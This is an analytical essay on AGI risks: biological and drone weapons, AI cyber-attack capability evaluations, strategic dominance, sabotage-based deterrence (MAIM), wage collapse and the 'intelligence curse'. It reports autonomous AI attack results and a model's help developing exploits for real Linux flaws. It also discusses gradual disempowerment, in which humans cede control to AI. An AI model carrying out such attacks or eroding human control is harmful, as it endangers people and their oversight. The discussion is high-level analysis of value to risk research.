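MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider non-biological weapons. They calculate that a drone the size of a large beetle takes up about 16 cubic centimetres, so 10 billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would take up 160,000 cubic metres. A large aircraft hangar holds about 250,000 cubic metres, so a government could hide such an arsenal. The calculation does not show that the drones could fly far enough, find their victims or get through a closed window. Small batteries run out quickly, and better AI does not remove that limit.

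A contagious disease is of little use to a ruler who wants to control a population, because it would also infect the ruler's own forces. Drones are better suited to repression because their owner can choose whom to attack. The greater danger from new pathogens comes from people who want mass death, or from a government that keeps them as a deterrent and releases them by accident.

AI could strengthen defences too. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens early. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab that will speed up medical research and try to prevent misuse. Such defences have to cover whole populations, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. RAND concludes that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining several, including limits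 on access and screening of materials.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks face much weaker practical obstacles than biological attacks do. AI can write and run the code itself, the main piece of equipment is a computer, and an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target's software. Criminals could use AI to repeat known attacks, experts to find new flaws, and a state to disable a rival's armed forces.

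The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself, based on how long a person would need to do them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not yet know whether these results mark the start of a faster trend.

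In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Each task tests a particular skill, so the institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes results from May in which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

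These attacks began with the attacker already inside a network that had no active defenders. In a real company, staff or security software might notice the intruder, disconnect the affected computers and change the passwords. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and noticing one ended the attack, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%. An AI that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would then succeed about 12% of the time. This would be a large improvement for one company but a smaller one for a country, because an attacker who had entered 20 such networks would still have a better than 90% chance of completing the attack in at least one.

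Newer models are more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework it published in 2025. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. These are the company's own figures, but the flaws are in real software, so the objection that simulations are too easy only partly applies.

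The same discoveries help defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical Linux findings to the system's maintainers, with proposed fixes. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, which makes defence easier here than in biology. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off.

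Keeping the best models from attackers may give defenders little extra time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that two weeks after OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, it put models with comparable abilities on general sale. The article concludes that banks must assume attackers have them too. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the public models have its strongest safeguards yet. Attackers would have to get past those safeguards or wait for a comparable model without them.

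### Whether one state could gain a decisive lead

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that whoever first controls superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may gain enough power through cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building it. The danger of concentrated power would then extend beyond one country's citizens to people in every other country.

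The argument depends on how much progress a lead in AI would bring. If AI makes technology advance s times as fast as usual, a country that is L years ahead in using it makes roughly L × s years of ordinary progress before its rival speeds up too. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's pace of a century of progress in a decade, s is 10, so a one-year lead would bring about ten years of ordinary progress.

Weapon designs are of little military use until somebody builds the weapons, however, and building factories takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could speed this up by building more robots. They estimate that a $100,000 robot able to do a person's job would pay for itself in less than six months, which would let the number of robots double about twice a year. No such robot exists yet, so a state with the first AGI might have designs for new weapons for some time before it had the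 factories to build them.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to prevent the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or from testing a bomb of its own. But it had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another world war. A state with a much larger lead, or with weapons that killed fewer people, might be less restrained.

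### Hidden forces and missile defence

A weaker state can deter a stronger one with nuclear weapons if some of them would survive a surprise attack. Nuclear powers therefore hide missiles on submarines and move others around on trucks. AI might weaken this protection by finding patterns in satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound that human analysts miss. It might also improve missile defences, which have to tell real warheads from decoys within minutes.

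These two abilities would be far more dangerous together. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If missile defences also stop 90% of the warheads that survive, each warhead has a 0.1% chance of reaching its target, and the chance that none gets through is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The attacker would still face a one in ten chance of losing a city. The real risk might be higher, because a single mistake, such as overlooking a tunnel, could leave many launchers intact.

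Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. In a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would end deterrence, because sensors have physical limits, particularly under the sea, and the defender can also use AI to plan movements and make better decoys. Their case seems stronger for the near future, since an attacker needs almost perfect results and can't rehearse the attack.

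AI could make war more likely even if nuclear forces remained secure. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces might order its commanders to launch at the first warning, which could be false. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related danger. A leading power that expected its rivals to develop effective missile defences might feel pressure to attack before those defences were ready.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

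Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed an answer to this problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence. These states could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every major power knew this, none would have much reason to race ahead. The three call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

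*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in a position of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each state from seeking dominance through AI. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable. States could agree on which projects would provoke sabotage and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Sabotage would also give a weaker state an alternative to nuclear threats.

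One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is. A government could miss a dangerous project if the breakthrough came from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot see. It could also mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance and bomb a harmless data centre.

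Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in the same year that mutual sabotage would probably not work. A state can keep backup copies of its models and spread its computers over many sites, so an attack might only delay it. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. A defender of MAIM can reply that a serious risk of sabotage is enough for deterrence, and that even a delay could make the leader lose its advantage. That reply would be much weaker if developers learned to train advanced AI in smaller, scattered data centres instead of a few enormous ones.

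Inspections could make false alarms less likely. Bengio notes that past nuclear treaties depended on ways to verify compliance, and that no reliable equivalent existed for AI when he wrote. He suggests building controls into the chips, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Rival states would have to agree to those controls before either believed it was about to win.

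## What it would take for people to become economically obsolete

AGI could displace people simply by doing their work for less money. This could lead to four losses, each of which can happen without the next: people lose their jobs, their wages fall, workers as a group receive a smaller share of national income, and a person's work stops earning enough to live on.

Even large-scale job losses do not have to lower wages. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, because machines had taken over most of the work. People who left farming found other jobs, and average wages rose several times over during the century.

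The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as factories and software. It can stay the same even when wages fall. If a recession cuts wages and profits by 10% each, workers are poorer but their share is unchanged.

Workers can become richer even if labour's share of income falls. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If AI raises income to 1,000 and workers receive 90, their share drops from 60% to 9%, but they earn 50% more.

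A person is economically obsolete when their work no longer earns enough to live on because machines do it more cheaply. They might still find paid work, but the pay would not cover food and rent. Obsolescence therefore depends on prices as well as wages. If AGI made food and housing very cheap, people could live on wages that would leave them destitute today.

### The cost of the machine as a ceiling on wages

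If a machine can do everything a worker does, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of work costs $0.50. A firm that pays its staff $20 an hour could save $19.50 per hour of work by switching, and firms that did not switch would lose customers to those that did. Either the wage would fall to about $0.50 an hour or the job would disappear.

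Fifty cents already buys about 750,000 words of output from GPT-6 Luna, the cheap OpenAI model in the surveillance estimates. Office wages have not fallen to $0.50, because the model cannot yet fully replace most office workers. Someone has to give it the right task, check the result and redo the parts it gets wrong. As long as that is true, AI can even raise the worker's wage, because each hour of human work produces more.

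Nobody knows how much computing it would take to replace an hour of most kinds of work. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour. At the low estimate, matching a brain would take ten chips, which would cap wages at $20 an hour. At the high estimate, it would take 1,000 chips and cost $2,000 an hour, so almost everyone would be cheaper than the machine.

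But software may need far less computing than a brain. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 10^14 operations to write a page of text. On the low estimate, a brain performs that many in about a hundredth of a second.

A shortage of chips could also keep the ceiling high at first. Using a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AGI needed as much computing as a brain does, it would be too scarce and expensive to replace most workers until companies had built many more data centres.

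### Trading with a better producer

Some economists object that people would still have something to sell. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo set out in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. Even a much weaker partner may be worth trading with, because an AGI cannot use the same time for two tasks.

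Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 10 contracts or translate 20 letters, while a person can write one contract or translate four letters. In the time the AI takes to translate a letter, it could write half a contract, whereas the person could write only a quarter of one in the time they take. If there is more work than the AI can do, the two together produce the most when the person translates.

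The AI could translate the same four letters in 12 minutes, so if its time costs $0.50 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $0.10 for an hour spent translating them. An hour spent writing a contract would earn the person at most $0.05. Specializing according to comparative advantage therefore doubles the most the person can earn, from $0.05 to $0.10 an hour.

The historian Gregory Clark has made a similar point about horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. There was always some wage at which an owner could have found work for a horse, but after engines arrived it was often too low to pay for feed. People, unlike horses, can own shares and vote. But those advantages come from property and politics, so they do not show that trade alone would support people who had only their work to sell.

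Restrepo also argues that comparative advantage would not guarantee that people keep any essential work. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the rest, the AI's output would keep growing while human output stayed roughly fixed. At some point it would become worthwhile to move some of the computing to the human tasks as well. Ricardo's example requires only one trading partner to specialise, so a large enough AI economy could do both kinds of work and set the price of each.

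### When wages would collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages might change on the way to AGI. They divide all work into small tasks of different complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises steadily. The tasks also depend on each other, so producing much more of one is of little use without the others.

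Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, with one unit of each doing the same amount of work. Each automated task then receives K/Φ units of machine work, and each remaining task receives L/(1 − Φ) units of human work. Human work is scarce, and earns more than machine work, as long as

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, there are enough tasks that only people can do to occupy everyone until machines can do 10/11, or about 91%, of all tasks. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to the machine's level. Wages start to fall before this threshold. In one example with this ratio of capital to labour, wages rise rapidly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they begin to fall, eventually losing about 85% of their value.

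Investment can delay the collapse in wages because more capital raises the level of automation at which it occurs. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
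| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages can collapse even though some tasks always remain for people. The long-run result depends on how fast machines take over the other tasks. In the simulations, faster automation makes wages grow faster as long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. These percentages depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, so they illustrate the relationship but do not predict where the limits lie in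 a real economy.

The "collapse" in wages here is a fall of 64%, from about 1.40 in the model's units, as implied by the starting values, to 0.50 after full automation. A similar fall would take a typical full-time American worker from about $62,000 a year to about $22,000, which is above the official poverty line for someone living alone but below it for a family of four. Output in the two AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.50, so labour's share of output shrinks towards zero. Nobody is unemployed, because the model assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it.

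In one extension of the model, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall to the machine's level even if some tasks always remain for people. In another, AI speeds up research, which makes everything more productive, including human work, and wages can rise again.

### Richer workers whom nobody needs

Restrepo reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary if it can. Producing food and energy, moving goods, science and policing are probably bottlenecks. The arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

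In his model, computers eventually take over some or all of every bottleneck task. People may keep some supplementary work, but only if their wages are too low for automation to be worth the computing. If everyone does the work in which they save the most computing, and all of that work can be automated, total output is

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing in the economy, H is the amount it would take to reproduce everyone's work, and A is the value produced by each unit of computing. The labour share is H/(Q + H). If the economy has 99 times as much computing as it would take to replace everybody, workers receive 1% of income. As Q grows, their share approaches zero, but their wages stay at the value of the computing they save.

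Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than before AGI. In his proof, some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce exactly what they produced before. In an efficient market this cannot increase total output, so their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least as much as their old output. This holds for workers as a group, but some individuals could still lose heavily. The argument fails if the zone needs scarce resources that the AGI economy also needs. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from work and such resources would rise in any case. A rise in combined income would not help a tenant who owned no land and faced a higher rent.

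Restrepo's disagreement with Korinek and Suh comes largely from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people produce everything by their own skill, without any computing. Korinek and Suh start with an economy full of machinery that makes human work scarce and valuable. In their model, the wage of 0.50 after the collapse is also what a worker would earn with no machines at all. Their comparison seems more relevant to people today, who already work with a great deal of machinery.

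Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss us. With a labour share of 1%, a strike by every worker in the country would reduce output by only about 1%. Workers could therefore lose their economic leverage while earning more than they do now. Arguments about political displacement depend only on this loss of leverage, not on anyone becoming too poor to live.

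### Work that people might keep

Physical work could keep its value for longer than office work. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, and Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground takes a great deal of computing even though people find it easy. Until a robot can do plumbing, the cost of machines doesn't limit what a plumber can earn, though plumbers might face more competition from people who lost office jobs and retrained. Once robots could do the work, their cost would limit plumbers' wages, and that limit would fall as robots improved. By the estimate cited earlier, a humanoid robot might one day cost less than $1 an hour to operate.

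Some customers may also prefer that a human do the work. Chess computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but people still watch human champions. In an economy with a national income of 100, workers might earn 60 in total. If national income grew to 1,000 and people spent just 10% of it on services that only humans could provide, the workers providing them would earn 100. This preference could support wages for as long as it lasted, provided that the money did not go mainly to a few stars.

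Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines were very good. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI could imitate the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Many people might not, especially if the AI was much cheaper. But live concerts and religious services are different, because the presence of other people is part of what attendees want.

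The law can also require that a human do a job. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests, judges and lawmakers, whose jobs a society may choose to keep even if machines could do them. Enough such jobs could keep human work scarce and wages growing. However, meeting a legal requirement may take very little human time. If a doctor has to approve every prescription but each check takes ten seconds, a hospital needs far fewer doctors. Korinek and Suh also find that deliberately slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output.

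### What the employment figures of 2026 show

The clearest signs of an effect so far come from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

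Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

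Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books more easily than knowledge they gain on the job. In support of this, young workers' employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly used it to help them work.

The same data show no sign of mass unemployment. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay did not show the same change as employment, so wages were not falling towards the cost of computing.

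The gap among young workers may not be entirely due to AI either. Employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The difference fell to 9 points when the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. It fell to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also accounted for interest rates and remote work. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at what universities teach. The gap was also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

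A second study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used a national household survey from June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*, which appears to cover another edition of the paper, quotes the researchers as saying that larger effects may come later.

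Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a café instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls without a rise in unemployment. Payroll records also cover far more young workers than a household survey does, so they can reveal smaller changes.

Unemployment was indeed higher among recent graduates than among all workers in June 2026, at 5.7% compared with 4.1%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). In OPB's version of the article, the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link with remote work, but in the payroll data, accounting for remote work alone reduced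 the 18-point difference only to 15. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives another reason to doubt that AI is the cause. Unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Most firms that use AI started recently, according to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Only 3.7% of firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a later rise from 18% to 22% within eight months. The earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes. The survey also counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the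 same as one that has automated its call centre.

All these figures describe AI that still needs people to direct and correct it, so they cannot confirm or refute a claim about AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise with automation for a long time and fall only when few tasks are left, so rising wages today are weak evidence that wages won't collapse later. A fall in junior hiring is weak evidence of obsolescence, because it could also be an ordinary shift of workers between occupations, like those that followed earlier inventions. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation, which would make the early figures look worse than the final result.

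More informative evidence would be experienced workers' wages falling towards the price of the computing that can replace them, while people who lost their jobs could not find similar pay elsewhere. Nothing published by October 2026 shows this across a whole economy.

### Capital and social mobility

Rudolf Laine, who developed the idea of the intelligence curse with Luke Drago, argues that AGI would make existing wealth more important than it is now. Laine disagrees with people who expect money to stop mattering once machines can produce almost everything, because even a very rich economy has limited resources. He adds that AGI would let the owners of money and machines get results without needing talented people.

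Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, yet SpaceX became far more successful. Laine attributes this to the difficulty of hiring the best people, who are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often more interested in their work than in their salary. An AI that matched the best human researchers could be copied for anyone who could pay for the chips, and it would work even on dull projects.

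Poor but talented people would lose their usual way of becoming rich or influential. An investor who now needs a founder could fund hundreds of AI-run companies instead, and a brilliant young scientist could offer little that a machine could not. Laine expects politics to change least, because most voters will probably still want to be governed by people.

A government could support everyone else with part of the wealth, so he does not predict that they would be poor. He fears a society in which people's positions never change. Suppose one person has $1 million and another has $10,000 when human work loses its value, and both invest in the same AI-run companies. If both fortunes grow by 18% a year, the rate at which the economy grows in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the smaller one is worth about $1.4 million after 30 years. Its owner is rich by today's standards, but the other person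 still has 100 times as much, and someone who started with no savings still has none.

Laine may overstate how secure the first owners of AI would be. Korinek and Suh expect that computing could earn very high returns at first but would earn ordinary returns once companies had built enough of it. Owners of land or minerals might then gain at the expense of AI companies. Owners can also make bad investments or divide a fortune among many heirs. But none of this would help people who owned nothing to begin with.

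Taxes could redistribute the wealth, though Laine considers a large redistribution unlikely. He relies on the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that the great reductions in inequality came from mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Income inequality did fall in most of Latin America in the 2000s without any such disaster. But the fall was modest and happened in countries whose economies still needed their people's work.

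## Whether governments would stop caring for people they do not need

A government with an AGI economy could easily afford to keep paying for schools, hospitals and pensions after its citizens' work had lost its value, but people disagree about whether it would want to. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a country that gets its income from AI to one that gets it from oil, and concludes that both have little reason to invest in their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without a coup or revolt.

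### The argument step by step

Both works rely on much the same reasoning about the state:

1. States gain from having healthy, educated people, who produce more, pay more tax and make better soldiers and officials.
2. AGI would end most of that gain.
3. In the long run, what states gain largely decides what they do.
4. States would therefore spend less on their people and pay less attention to their wishes.

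Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people only because they bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A state that taxes a varied economy becomes richer if it builds schools and roads, runs honest courts and helps the unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

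Governments educate people partly for economic gain, but the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that they also use schools to teach obedience. A ruler who wanted obedient citizens might keep schools open after AGI, though pupils might learn little that is useful to them.

Some people doubt that AGI would completely end what governments gain from educated workers, because parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that somebody would still have to pay for the school. A government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay, and parents without wages could not afford to.

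Another common reply is that companies need customers, so they would want people to have money. But if companies as a group give people $100 to spend in their shops, they get the $100 back and lose the goods. Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to trade land, energy, chips and robots with each other instead, perhaps to make themselves more secure or to settle Mars.

The claim that incentives decide what states do is harder to establish. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist an incentive for a long time, but argue in a later essay in The Intelligence Curse that material conditions have shaped societies throughout history. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies developed strict hierarchies, whereas industrial states needed educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. They also cite research on ancient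 weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate battles. Once smiths could work iron, states could arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

These examples show tendencies across many societies and long periods, so they are less useful for predicting what one government would do in the ten years after AGI. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were also industrial states that needed educated workers as much as Britain did.

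Drago and Laine attribute the tendency to competition. A state that treats its people well but fights or trades badly may lose to one that treats its own people worse. However, competition can force a state to change only if falling behind has serious consequences. States have rarely conquered each other outright since 1945, and many poor and badly run states have survived.

### Where the two works differ

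In Drago and Laine's account, ordinary people lose and the people who own or govern AI win, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think there may eventually be no human winners. Like Aguirre, they expect competition to push companies and governments into handing decisions to AI until even the people at the top have little control, which could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

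Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich and enjoy low crime and good public services, but have little influence over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Drago and Laine's worst case is that people cannot earn enough to live on and nobody helps them.

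The two works also disagree about redistribution. Drago and Laine believe that a state with strong institutions could share the wealth and escape the curse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying everyone an income from AI profits would make people more dependent on the state while the state needed them less. A government funded by income tax loses money if its people stop working, but one that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop the payments. This is a reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but redistribution is still worth having because people with neither wages nor payments would be weaker still.

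Only Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as central. They expect AI to produce much of what people read and watch, and to act as a companion and adviser to many people. Voters might then come to favour changes that reduced their own power. If so, a country could keep free elections but lose the protection they normally give.

### What a citizen is worth to a ruler

Suppose a state spends $10,000 on a citizen's health and education, which raises the citizen's output by $40,000. If the state takes 40% of this in tax, it gets back $16,000, a profit of $6,000. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, so the same spending raises the citizen's output by only $4,000. The state gets back $1,600 and loses $8,400.

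Fear of revolt can still justify the spending. If a successful revolt would cost the ruler $200,000 per citizen in lost revenue, and the spending makes one 5 percentage points less likely, that reduction is worth $10,000 per citizen. But surveillance and automated force might make a revolt so unlikely to succeed that the spending lowers the risk by only 1 point, which is worth $2,000 per citizen.

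| Situation | Extra tax | Value of the lower risk of revolt | Ruler's gain or loss after spending $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | $16,000 | $10,000 | Gain of $16,000 |
| AGI, but people can still revolt | $1,600 | $10,000 | Gain of $1,600 |
| AGI with surveillance and automated force | $1,600 | $2,000 | Loss of $6,400 |

A purely selfish ruler spends the money only if

(tax rate × extra output) + (reduction in risk × what the ruler would lose) > cost.

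In this example, AGI alone does not end the spending, because the ruler stops only when machines have replaced both the citizen's work and the soldiers who might have sided with the citizen.

The calculation leaves out how rich the state would be. If AI brought in revenue of $500,000 per citizen, the $10,000 would be only 2% of it. A ruler who gave the people 2% of revenue out of goodwill would give each of them $400 if revenue were $20,000 per citizen, but the full $10,000 if it were $500,000. In a democracy, goodwill would not be necessary as long as elections still worked, because a candidate who promised everyone $10,000 at a cost of 2% of the budget would easily beat one who promised nothing.

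A richer ruler also has more to lose. If a revolt would cost $500,000 per citizen instead of $200,000, lowering the risk by 1 percentage point is worth $5,000 per citizen. That amount plus the $1,600 in tax still does not cover the cost, but a reduction of 1.7 points would be enough. Great wealth therefore makes rulers more willing to buy off the population unless they feel almost completely safe.

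Drago and Laine object that a state which paid its people from AI taxes could fall behind its rivals. How far behind depends on how much it pays. Suppose a country that reinvests all its AI revenue grows by 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and that growth falls in proportion to the share it spends on its people. If it spends 2% of that revenue on them, it grows by about 17.6% a year, and after 30 years its economy is about 9% smaller than that of a rival that spent nothing on its people. If it spends 40%, its economy is about 85% smaller. On these assumptions, competition would put much more pressure on an equal division of the wealth than on a basic income.

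The counterargument from wealth gives fairly good reason to think that people need not starve, but less reason to think that they would have a fair share or any say in public life. It also depends on the ruler feeling at least slight goodwill or having to win votes, and some rulers of oil states have had neither reason to share.

### What oil money does to politics

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, not on taxing its people's work. The resource curse is the disputed finding that such wealth tends to make governments less accountable and development worse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, which they call the intelligence curse, on any state that lives on taxes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Oil, they report, supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.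 They suggest that a country is falling under the intelligence curse when its revenue comes to resemble that of the oil states.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would not run out.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a weak example to use in support of the intelligence curse, which is about a rich state that neglects its people, because the Congolese state is poor. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet almost three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the country has suffered decades of war. Its government collects about $100 a year per person from all sources, so even a generous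 one could provide very little.

The research on oil is more relevant. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed it and found robust evidence that oil and gas wealth helps authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Such wealth is also linked to the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between resource wealth and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with each other, which can be misleading. For example, a country with weak institutions may attract little business apart from oil drilling, so it would be both undemocratic and dependent on oil even if oil did no political harm. Haber and Menaldo instead used data from 1800 to 2006 to examine whether each country became less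 democratic as its own resource income grew, and they found no general tendency for this to happen.

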